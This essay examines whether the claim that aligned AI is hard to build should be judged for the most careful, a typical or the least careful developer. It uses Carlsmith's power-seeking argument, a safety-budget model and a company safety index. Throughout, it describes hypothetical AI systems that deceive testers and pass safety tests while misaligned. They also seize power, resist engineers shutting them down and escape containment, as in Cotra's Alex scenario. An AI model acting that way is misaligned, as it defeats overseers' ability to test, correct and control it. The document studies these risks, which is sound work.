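# Whether alignment difficulty should be judged for the most careful or the least careful AI developer

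## The claim that aligned AI is harder to build, and the developer it leaves unnamed

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. How hard this will be for very capable systems is one of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI. The difficulty of a task can depend on which company is doing it, but people tend to argue about alignment as if its difficulty depended only on the task. Suppose two companies are about to finish the same advanced system, and aligning it would take either of them an extra year of work. The more careful company will do the full year, while its rival will do two weeks and then release the system. Is alignment difficult in this case?

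Alignment takes a year of work for either company, so by that measure it is equally hard for both. But the laboratory will probably end up with an aligned system, and the rival almost certainly won't. If "hard" refers to the chance of success, anyone who forecasts that alignment will be hard needs to have a particular developer in mind.

The forecast comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He has since joined the AI developer Anthropic, though he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that he writes only for himself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the case for Carlsmith's 2021 argument but still treats it as a leading formulation.

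### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those objectives. Carlsmith assigns each premise a credence, his subjective probability that it is true given that the premises before it are true.

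| | Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3 | Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
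| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

The credences multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith holds them loosely, and his low and high values for the same calculation give results from about 1% to about 40%. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that his total had risen above 10% and that he had become more worried, especially about premises two to five, which include the one about difficulty. He gave no new figure for any of them. The 65% for the first premise also looks dated, since Carlsmith writes in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, that people may well build superintelligent agents, systems far better than any human expert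 at almost every cognitive task, quite soon.

Carlsmith words the third premise, the difficulty premise, in several ways in the 2021 report, most fully next to the credences. There he predicts that systems "that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed", where PS stands for power-seeking, will be "much harder to develop" than systems that would be "practically PS-misaligned if deployed" but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". He adds in parentheses that the misalignment counts "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this". These unnamed decision-makers are the closest the wording comes to mentioning a developer.

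### What the words mean

Carlsmith defines alignment in terms of misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price isn't misaligned, because the failure didn't come from its objectives. In his talk, he compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who cleverly steals from the company, and only the second is misaligned.

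Much misaligned behaviour is harmful without threatening humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but supplies only one during certain storms. This is a serious problem for the people left without electricity. Catastrophe becomes a concern when such a system is power-seeking, meaning that it tries to gain or keep power that nobody meant it to have. It might hack into other computers to improve its calculations, or resist the engineers who want to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects power-seeking because power helps with almost any objective, so a planning system with a bad objective will usually have some reason to seek more of it.

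He then separates two standards. A fully PS-aligned system would never seek power in ways its developers did not intend, on any physically possible input. A practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid this on the inputs it actually receives. The difficulty premise uses the practical standard, and "aligned" will have that sense from here on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment more broadly, as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values in general, which would also cover the grid system's failure in the storm.

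Carlsmith uses "deploy" to mean moving a system out of development and testing into a position of real influence, including influence through people who follow its advice. He treats deployment as a single moment, like a product launch, though he grants that it often happens gradually. He calls it unintentional deployment when a system breaks out of its test environment into the outside world.

The phrase "superficially attractive" excludes failures that anyone would notice. If a cleaning robot killed the cat in every home it entered, its maker would probably find the problem before selling any, and would recall the robot if not. Carlsmith worries about systems that do well in testing and offer, or seem to offer, profit, social benefit or strategic advantage. Such a system might be deceiving its testers, or it might behave well on everything they tried and badly on something they didn't think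 of.

The premise compares two products that look alike at release, and Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting the aligned one to be harder to build comes from ordinary engineering. A plane that flies safely in most weather is harder to build than one that just flies, because safety takes additional effort. He adds three reasons why the problem may be worse for AI than for aircraft. Developers understand poorly how their systems work. A system with bad objectives may have an incentive to pass the tests meant to catch it. And unlike a crashed plane, an escaped system could copy itself and spread, as an engineered virus might.

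### Where the developer drops out

Despite listing these reasons, Carlsmith is guarded about the overall difficulty. He thinks full alignment is going to be very difficult, but he finds it "harder to reason in the abstract" about practical alignment, because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. A system that is brilliant at one kind of cancer research but useless at hacking or persuasion may need little more than a locked-down computer, while a general-purpose agent with internet access would probably need more.

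That list of things practical alignment depends on doesn't include the developer. But the developer decides how general the system will be, how to train it, what it may access and who monitors it, and all of these decisions shape the three items on the list. This part of Carlsmith's report mostly refers to the developer as "you" or "we". He warns, for example, that if you lack full alignment, you are trying to control powerful agents that would seize power given certain opportunities. He doesn't specify whether "you" have a thousand safety researchers or none.

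Carlsmith distinguishes between developers only in the next part, on deployment. He first goes through the reasons for and against releasing a system, explicitly simplifying by treating the decision-makers as a unit. He drops this simplification when he turns to the number of actors, which he expects to grow over time. Some may trust their own systems too much, give little weight to the harm, or care more about profit and power than about what happens to others. Some may work beyond the reach of regulators and courts. He concludes that "even if many actors are adequately cautious and responsible, some plausibly won't be."

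In that discussion, Carlsmith observes that safety can be correlated between developers who never coordinate, and gives the ease of practical alignment as one source of the correlation. If alignment turns out to be easy, it will tend to be easy for everyone. He treats difficulty as a condition all developers share, though they respond to it differently. This is a coherent way to divide the subject, but it suits the first measure in the two-company case, the year of work, much better than the second.

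Carlsmith doesn't keep strictly to this division, however. When he explains his 40% for the difficulty premise, he mentions variations in caution and social responsibility as one reason someone might knowingly deploy a system that could be misaligned. These variations bear on the second half of the comparison, whether a misaligned system is attractive to deploy. The premise doesn't specify who must find the system attractive, and a system that tempts one company may appall another. Carlsmith partly addresses this in his comments on premise four, where the misaligned systems are tempting "to some at least". He never specifies which developer must find aligned systems harder to build. The shorter versions of the argument in his appendix leave this open too, as does Thorstad's restatement, which labels the premise "Alignment Difficulty".

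Thorstad's own objection is that the usual defences of the premise show at most that power would be useful to many agents, not that they would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He points out that money would be useful to him, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. If he is right, the premise loses much of its support whichever developer one has in mind. Naming the developer would settle what the premise claims, but it wouldn't restore that support.

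Carlsmith's later essays offer better terms for that. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* separates the "problem profile", the underlying technical facts, from the "competence profile", how well people respond to them. It also gives each developer a "safety range", the most powerful systems that developer can build and deploy safely. Two companies can face the same technical facts and have very different safety ranges. In these terms, the system that needs a year of work is within the laboratory's safety range but outside the rival's.

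### Three ways to fill the gap

How difficult alignment is depends on which developer's chances of success define the difficulty. Among developers able to build advanced AI, the natural choices are the most careful, a typical one, and the least careful.

Applied to the most careful developer, the premise says that even a company with the skill and patience to do the extra work would find an aligned system much harder to build than an attractive misaligned one, and might well fail. This is the most demanding version of the premise. If it is true, and if more careful developers are also more competent, the premise is true of all other developers too. A single clear success would count heavily against this version, and it is false in the two-company case, because the laboratory builds an aligned system. This reading is close to what Carlsmith means in his later essay by "solving" the alignment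 problem, which requires only that some actor gain safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He stresses that one actor's solution may come too late to prevent others from losing control of their systems.

If the developer is a typical one, the premise is about whether a company with the usual staff, tests and deadlines would end up with an aligned system. This is the most natural reading of a general forecast, but also the vaguest. With only two companies, one patient and one hasty, neither is typical. With ten, the answer may depend on whether one counts companies or the systems they have in use, since one large developer could supply most of the systems. A method can also work without being in general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that present safeguards, even effective ones, do not ensure safety by themselves, because their adoption varies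 between developers.

The premise is much easier to satisfy when judged for the least careful developer. It then requires only that making an AI useful doesn't more or less align it as well, so that a company doing the minimum will probably fail to align its AI. The rival with its two weeks makes this version true. Carlsmith argues that even very incautious developers will probably test a good deal before they deploy, because a system that ignores instructions or misreads what people want isn't worth much. That is a reason to doubt the objection that this version is trivially true because someone will always make no effort at all. The open question is whether the testing that makes a product useful is also enough to make it aligned. The extreme form of this reading uses the standard that Carlsmith calls "fully competitive safety", under which a safe developer can keep pace with even extremely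 incautious ones.

The choice of developer matters for catastrophic risk because a careful laboratory's success at alignment does not remove the danger if a less careful developer can deploy a misaligned system that others cannot stop.

How careless the least careful developer might be also depends on who counts as a developer, and open weights make that harder to settle. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does, and they are open when anyone can download, run and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that releasing them is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. Someone who could never have trained the model can then modify and deploy it, and might be far less careful than any company able to train it.

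Carlsmith probably had no particular developer in mind, but his explanation of the 40% leans towards the typical one. He expects "default forms of testing" to expose many problems in advance, and he thinks alignment might not be so hard if people keep "realistic levels of control" over what their systems can do and where they operate. Those sound like assumptions about reasonably competent organisations working under normal incentives. A reader who is thinking of the best laboratory in the world, or of the most reckless company able to compete with it, therefore has no good reason to use his estimate.

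## How a developer's effort and skill enter the difficulty

Adapting Carlsmith's 40% to a particular developer requires separating how much work alignment takes from how much of that work the developer will do. Let R be the alignment requirement, meaning the extra time, compute, skill and testing needed to make a system of a given capability aligned and not merely useful. Let B be the developer's safety budget, meaning how much of this extra work it is willing and able to do before deployment. The developer fails if R exceeds B, so its chance of failure is P(R > B).

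R covers only the extra work, so it excludes teaching a model to follow instructions, which any company must do to sell one. R is uncertain because nobody knows what it will take to align systems much more capable than today's.

R was a year for both of the two companies, but one had a safety budget of a year and the other had two weeks. This is shared difficulty, where R is the same for every developer and only their safety budgets determine who fails. It is a reasonable starting point, given the correlation Carlsmith expects between developers, but R can also differ between them, because a narrow research tool may take less work to align than a general agent.

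### What goes into a safety budget

People who call a developer careful usually mean that it is willing to delay a release for safety. But its lead, the time it has before rivals match its capabilities, limits how long it can wait. A company that would like to spend a year on alignment may stop after three months if a rival is about to release an equally capable system. How much the company gets done in those three months depends on its staff's competence and its compute.

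One can measure R in months of work by a reference team, such as the safety staff of a good laboratory with their usual compute. A developer's budget is then the number of months it spends multiplied by its speed relative to that team. It spends as many months as it is willing to, up to the limit its lead allows.

Suppose a small, conscientious company has a year's lead and uses all of it. It has few experienced researchers and little compute, so it works at an eighth of the reference speed, and its budget is a month and a half. A large company that cares much less about the risk spends only six weeks but works at four times the reference speed, so its budget is six months. If R is three months, only the large company succeeds. The developer with the largest budget has the best chance, and it may not be the one most worried about the risk.

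Multiplying months by speed probably overstates what money can buy, because some work is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. Researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next, and four teams can't observe six months of a system's behaviour in six weeks. The larger the serial share of R, the more willingness and lead matter compared with compute.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn* gives a similar list of what a group would need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without disaster. The group has to be highly safety-conscious and have enough of a resource advantage to reach AGI with more than a year of lead. It also needs good secrecy, or it will lose that lead as soon as it has it. Secrecy matters for alignment because a company whose methods leak has less time to work on it.

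### The alignment tax

The extra cost of making an AI aligned is called the *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk. Christiano saw a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. He described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment".

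Yudkowsky's *Aligning adds time* (2017) had put the idea in terms of time. It compares two projects with the same ideas about how to build capable AI and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less. So if the corner-cutting project takes two years, the careful one would normally take at least three.

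Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe needs far more testing before launch if nobody can repair it afterward. He expects a careful AI project to build monitoring tools, perhaps including a separate AI that inspects the main one. People would have to approve the system's major actions, which would limit how fast it could work. When something strange happened, the team would stop to find out why, while a careless team would try patches until the system seemed to run again.

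These comparisons make it plausible that R is well above zero, but they say little about its size because they range from one and a half times as much work to a hundred times as much. A project can also meet the definition's 25% standard and still fail almost three times out of four, so the 50% is the minimum needed for a modest chance at alignment. A higher chance would presumably require more, so any figure for the tax is incomplete without the corresponding probability of success.

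Later uses of the term are broader. In markovial and Dakara's *Alignment Tax*, the tax can be developer time, compute or lost performance. If the tax is zero, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and if it is at its maximum, aligning a system makes it useless. *Alignment Tax* also reports Christiano's distinction between developers being willing to pay the tax and researchers reducing it by making useful algorithms easier to align. Paying the tax means raising B, usually one developer at a time, while reducing it lowers R for everyone who can use the improved algorithms.

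Machine-learning researchers often use "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean a loss of performance on tests. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared models with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Among models further trained on code, the prompt reduced the performance of the smaller ones but improved that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

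The tax in this sense can be small even when R is very large. A method might not lower any score but still take years to invent, and the scores don't show whether the model is aligned in situations that nobody tested. The scores do affect what developers are willing to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and barely reduce capability. B may therefore shrink as R grows, because a company that would accept a two-week delay might not start on a method that takes six months. B could also grow if alarming failures persuade a company to spend longer than it had planned. The example below leaves out both effects and treats each budget as fixed.

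### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how hard alignment is or of any real company's budget. Suppose R has a median of six months and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits a quantity that can't be negative and that people might misjudge by a factor of ten. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5, R has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.3 and 27 months, a 5% chance of being under half a month, and a 5% chance of being over about six years.

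For a developer with a budget of B months, the chance of failure is

P(R > B) = Φ(ln(6/B) / 1.5),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let the most careful developer have a budget of 12 months. Then ln(6/12) / 1.5 is about −0.46, and 32% of the curve lies below that point. A typical developer with three months fails 68% of the time, and the least careful developer, with half a month, fails 95% of the time.

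All three developers face the same technical problem, but the most careful one will probably align its system, while the other two will probably fail. Even the most careful developer fails almost a third of the time, so it may still not be careful enough.

The choice of developer sometimes matters less than this. In the next table, only the median of R changes, while the budgets and the spread stay the same.

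| Median of R | Most careful (12 months) | Typical (3 months) | Least careful (half a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Half a month | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 6 months | 32% | 68% | 95% |
| 6 years | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 years | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If alignment typically takes a day, almost any developer will manage it, and if it takes 50 years, almost none will. In both cases, it matters little which developer a forecaster has in mind. It matters most when the median time required lies between the time budgets of the least careful and most careful developers. With a median of about two and a half months, the most careful developer fails 14% of the time and the least careful 86%. Two forecasters could agree completely about the technical problem and still report these two numbers because they had different developers in mind.

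The gap between developers also depends on the spread of R. If everyone knew that R was exactly six months, the most careful developer would always succeed and the other two would always fail. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of R were 3 instead of 1.5, the most and least careful developers would fail 41% and 80% of the time, a smaller gap than before. Someone who has very little idea how hard alignment is should therefore expect their forecast to depend less on the choice of developer.

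### Why misaligned systems look better to careless developers

So far the example covers only the chance of getting an aligned system. The difficulty premise compares this with how easy it is to get a misaligned system that looks attractive to deploy, and that ease also depends on the developer.

Carlsmith divides the decision to deploy into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about. Those beliefs depend partly on how hard they have looked for problems and how good their testing tools are. Imagine 100 misaligned systems that all do useful work. Twenty are so good at deception that they pass every test, and each round of testing catches half of the remaining others. After one round, 60 still look safe. After five rounds, only 22 or 23 do. A developer that tests less will be tempted to deploy far more misaligned systems, though no amount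 of this testing gets the number below 20.

A developer may also find a system attractive while knowing that it could be misaligned. The developer might expect to profit before anything goes wrong, think it could contain the damage, or fear that a competitor will deploy first. So when a forecaster switches from the most careful developer to the least careful, aligned systems become harder to get and attractive misaligned ones become easier to get.

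Carlsmith points out that even careless developers need systems that work, which limits how careless they can be. Failures are also expensive. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A developer that does no testing is therefore unlikely to get as far as deploying a very capable system, so the least careful developer worth considering is one that tests whether its product works but checks for little else.

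Those tests might not catch power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where the animals design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. The vaccines work, but the chimpanzees don't care about being helpful and would take power if it got them more food. By testing them, the scientists would learn how useful they are and find it harder to resist giving them work outside the laboratory, without learning what they would do there once they had the chance to take over.

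Doing some alignment work can be worse than doing none. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough that its developer gains from deploying it but not safe enough for society, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If R is six months, a developer that stops after two days may have a product nobody wants, while one that stops after two months may have a misaligned product that sells well. Both count as failures in the worked example, but the second developer is probably more dangerous.

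### How forecasters have described a developer's care

Few forecasts of AI risk give a budget in months. They more often describe what the developer does or how much support its safety staff have.

Ajeya Cotra gave an early and detailed description of one developer's safety effort in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, rewarding it for results that human judges like. Magma makes what Cotra calls a "naive safety effort". It works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations, but takes only the most basic and obvious steps against an AI takeover. When the staff catch Alex deceiving someone, they penalise this in training and then test Alex on fresh examples. Eventually Alex passes every safety test they can set up.

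Cotra argues that this training would teach Alex to look safe. Human judges make mistakes, so Alex would sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them, and if it understood its training well, it would learn when it could get away with this. Once many copies of Alex were working in the outside world under weak supervision, seizing control would become the best way to secure more reward, or to pursue almost any other goal. Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can and this kind of training scales far enough. Thorstad's objection applies to the last step of the story, since power being useful to Alex doesn't prove that Alex would try to take it.

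Cotra used the naive safety effort as a starting point for analysis, not as a prediction that companies would do no more. It still usefully describes a developer that has a real safety budget but misdirects it. In Cotra's view, this effort is enough to fix the problems that would keep a model off the market, such as prejudiced speech or deleting people's code. If that is right, the commercial pressure that Carlsmith describes makes every serious developer do much safety work, but little of it counts towards R.

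According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a later interview with Cotra, essentially all frontier companies plan to make superintelligence safe by moving much of their AI labour from speeding up progress to protective work once AI begins to automate AI research. This could make a company's safety budget many times larger without lengthening its lead. The budget would also depend heavily on the company's willingness to assign AI researchers to safety when it could use them to get ahead.

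In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, distinguishes four situations an AI company might be in.

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if they try hard to get around its safety measures.
- A rushed reasonable developer takes the risk seriously, but is in too much of a hurry to carry out its precautions carefully.
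- A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the developer would as soon see AI take over as see its enemy win.

The safety case regime is defined by a target level of risk, while the other three describe effort and circumstances. A developer could aim for 1% risk and miss badly because R was larger than it thought. Willingness alone is also a poor measure of care, because the rushed reasonable developer is willing but lacks time.

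Shlegeris then looks at a rushed unreasonable company where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of the company's compute, and they can only use measures that don't inconvenience anyone else, because the company will drop any that do. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially.

Some commenters on the post doubted this. A proportional share for ten people out of about a thousand researchers would be 1% of the compute, but one commenter thought 0.3% more likely because the company would see their work as less useful than other research. The same commenter argued that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, although monitoring the company's own use of its AI might come close. If the budget is proportional to compute, and 3% gave the team three months of work in the worked example, 0.3% would give it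 nine days, and the chance of failure would rise from 68% to 98%. The commenter still thought ten people could do useful work, which suggests that the first few days of effort may be worth more than a simple proportion implies.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) assigns probabilities to the levels of a similar scale. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capabilities. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment. In Plan D, a small team does the work with limited compute and little support from its company, much like Shlegeris's ten people. In Plan E, hardly anyone works on misalignment.

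Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These estimates are one person's judgement, and nobody can check them against past cases, but they show how much a forecast can change with the level of effort assumed. Quoting either number without naming the plan would badly misrepresent Greenblatt's view.

The plans differ in what governments do as well as in how developers behave. Plan A would give even an indifferent company ten years, so government action accounts for part of the difference between 7% and 75%. Plans C, D and E come closer to comparing companies under the same conditions. Takeover also differs from failing to align a system, since people might still contain a misaligned system after its release. In the worked example, the chance of failure is 2% with a ten-year budget and 95% with half a month, but there is no reason to expect those figures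 to match Greenblatt's.

### The view that no developer would succeed

Greenblatt's estimates imply that enough time and effort would remove most of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree, at least for present methods. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

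*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website, responds to the hope that careless companies won't be competent enough to be dangerous. It argues that no team could build superintelligence safely with modern methods. It also argues that even if this were possible, an AI company would almost certainly botch it, and that today's more cautious companies are still reckless. The first argument is that R is larger than any budget a company could have, and the second is that real budgets would be too small even if R were manageable. Only the first makes the choice of developer irrelevant, because a more competent company could in principle overcome the second problem.

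The worked example shows how strong the claim about R is. The median of R would have to be about 22 years for the most careful developer to fail 98% of the time despite a full year of work. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to current techniques, so they could accept that a better understanding of AI would reduce R, but they deny that any company can succeed by being more careful with the methods it already has.

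*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a direct reply to the book. Its author accepts that AI takeover is plausible but thinks the book's argument is compatible with any probability between 10% and 90%. In the reply's main scenario, developers only need an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. They ask it to build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, and that system builds the next one. Each system has to align only a slightly more capable successor, so developers never have to align a superintelligence themselves. Because developers could run thousands of copies at high speed, the AIs might do more alignment research in a few months than the whole field has done so far.

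Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of plan in the book. According to the reply, they think a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the problem, and one clever enough to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust. The reply's author answers that many copies of a trustworthy one-year researcher could be enough, and sees no strong reason to expect an AI to turn against its developers on tasks very similar to the ones it trained on.

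Several commenters thought that the reply assumed what it needed to prove, because training can only reward good alignment research if someone can recognise it. One of them recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human judges couldn't tell the difference. An AI might similarly learn to produce alignment plans that only look good. The author answered that a slightly weaker system, itself aligned, checks each system's work, so humans only have to judge the first system's work.

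Shlegeris also disagrees with the book, for a more general reason. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he argues that there will be many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence. He says that by the time anyone builds it, researchers will have worked with AI much more powerful than today's and will be used to seeing it do harmful things that nobody intended.

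The reply shows that R could be much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but not that it is. The plan depends on the first research system, which could pass its faults on to all of its successors if it only appeared to follow instructions. If the plan can work, its success depends heavily on who carries it out, because someone has to check that first system properly, give it enough compute for safety research, and stop if its successors start to behave strangely. A company with a year's lead might do all of this, while one that allows itself two weeks would probably skip most of it.

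## How far apart today's developers are

In the worked example, the most careful developer had 24 times the safety budget of the least careful one. Nobody can check that ratio against real companies, because they don't publish how many months they would spend on alignment before a release. Outsiders have to judge companies by what they publish about their precautions and how their models behave in tests. The ranking of companies differs depending on which of the two is used.

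### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) compares the precautions of nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

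The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). They graded against an absolute standard, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

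| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

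The top three companies form a group of their own, because the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A forecaster who takes the median of the nine companies as the typical developer would be picturing Z.ai, which has a D- and no published safety framework. Weighting companies by number of users would probably make the typical developer much more like OpenAI.

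The existential safety domain is the closest to alignment. It covers a company's strategy for controlling systems at least as capable as humans, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The companies' letter grades are also closest together in this domain, with 1.3 points between the best and the worst, compared with at least 2.3 in every other domain. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which did better mainly because of their research and their help to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

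In this panel's judgement, the companies differ a great deal in how openly they test and govern their systems, but much less in how ready they are to control a superhuman one. The real difference in readiness could be larger than 1.3 points, because no company can score below an F. A company with a small safety team could get the same grade as a company with none.

### What the grades can show

The index mostly measures published practice, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just doesn't disclose good ones. For example, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are true.

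Relying on published evidence may be unfair to Chinese companies. American developers tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese developers more often follow government standards, including drafts that aren't yet in force. Chinese rules require security assessments before some releases, but no binding national rule deals explicitly with the most extreme risks. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. The reviewers still objected to companies leaving existential safety entirely to the government, which one reviewer called "complete passivity".

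The panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very worried about advanced AI, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. A worried panel might well grade everyone too harshly, but that wouldn't explain why companies with detailed safety frameworks rank above companies with none. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. That could help explain Mistral's own position at the bottom.

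For estimating a safety budget, the grades are best treated as evidence of a company's willingness to spend time on safety. They are weak evidence of how fast its safety staff work or how long its lead is. Grade points also don't convert into months, so although Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, its budget could be twice as large or a hundred times as large.

None of the 37 indicators conclusively shows whether a company's models are aligned. The current harms domain comes closest, since it includes standard tests of honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse, but it also covers privacy, military work and past incidents. Reviewers warned that passing the tests amounts to little more than "basic functionality". Still, companies rank differently in this domain than they do overall. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C-, while Meta gets a D-, partly because of harm to children on its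 products. One reviewer thought Alibaba's test results were better than expected.

### The weakened pledges to pause

A company that pledges to pause promises to take more time for safety work, whatever its rivals do, if its next system is about to become dangerous and that work isn't finished. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges.

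Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary, but the third version of its safety framework commits it only to considering a pause, and its decision depends partly on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and the reviewers thought Meta had backslid too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

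These conditions make the most careful developer's safety effort depend partly on the least careful developer's. If Anthropic decides how long to wait by looking at its competitors, a reckless company that catches up could lead it to spend less time on alignment. The gap between the two would then narrow because Anthropic had become less careful.

Companies can still do better than they promise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model development, partly to make sure it could monitor the models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Anthropic has since delayed training its next model and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Both companies also support an option to slow down or pause together, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including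 the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The weaker pledges therefore don't prove that these companies will do less, but forecasters now have to guess what a company would do under pressure, where before they had at least a written commitment.

### The legal minimum

Laws could narrow the gap by forcing the least careful developers to do more. Three American states have passed laws for this purpose. *New York RAISE Act*, from the payments news site The Paypers (November 2026), describes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million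 for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as the New York law. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no truly independent review of safety testing at any company, so such audits would be new even for the leaders.

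The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same figure to decide who must publish a framework, but also requires that the developer has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A start-up with little revenue can therefore avoid the main duties however capable its models are, and so can a university group or someone who downloads a model and modifies it cheaply.

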